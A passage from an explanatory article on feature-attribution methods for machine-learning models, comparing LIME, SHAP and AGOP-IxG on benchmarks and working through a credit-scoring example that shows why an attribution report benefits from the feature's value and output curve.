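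A second measure in the benchmark counts how many of the relevant features each method ranks at the top. On the linear task, LIME scored highest at 0.915, followed by AGOP-IxG at 0.895 and SHAP at 0.801. A fixed list that put the five relevant features first for every datapoint would have scored a perfect 1. A method can therefore score well on this measure even if its attributions ignore the feature's value.

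On two real datasets, Katakam replaced the features that each method ranked highest on average with their means and retrained the network. The five methods' results differed by less than 3%, so the choice of method hardly mattered for ranking features across either dataset. AGOP-IxG came last on one and third on the other. For single predictions, the benchmark results give some reason to prefer AGOP-IxG or SHAP if the user wants contributions relative to the mean, and AGOP-IxG is faster when there are many predictions to explain.

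### Showing the value and the output curve

No single score can answer all four questions, but a short report can answer the first three if it shows the feature's value and the output curve next to the score. Suppose a bank's model calculates

score = 3·min(balance, 10) + 0.5·income − 4·(missed payments)

with balance and income in thousands of dollars, and approves applications that score at least 50. An applicant has a balance of $12,000, an income of $40,000 and two missed payments. Her score is 30 + 20 − 8 = 42. The bank compares her with a typical approved applicant, who scores 54.

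| Feature | Her value | Reference | Contribution | Effect of a small increase | Change that would reach 50 by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | $12,000 | $8,000 | +6 | None | None |
| Income | $40,000 | $60,000 | −10 | +0.5 per $1,000 | $16,000 more |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −8 | −4 for each one | 2 fewer |

The contributions add up to −12, the difference between 42 and 54. The output curve for her balance, with her other values held fixed, contains the following points:

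| Balance | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12 | 27 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

The curve shows why her balance would contribute +6 at any value from $10,000 upwards. She can also see from the curve, but not from the contribution alone, that saving more won't help, that she could spend $2,000 without affecting her score, and that spending $4,000 would lower it by 6.

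Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting an attribution's assumptions along with its scores. In this example, the report should name the reference applicant, because a comparison with the average applicant could change the +6, for example to 0 if the average balance is $10,000 or more. For LIME, the report should also state whether binning was on and, if so, give the bin's edges.

The last column covers only changes to one feature at a time. Because this model is additive, she can combine them herself. An income of $48,000 and one missed payment would also bring her to 50. If the features interacted, the bank would have to run the model on each combination. The bank should also mark the changes she can't make, since a payment she has already missed may stay on her record for years.
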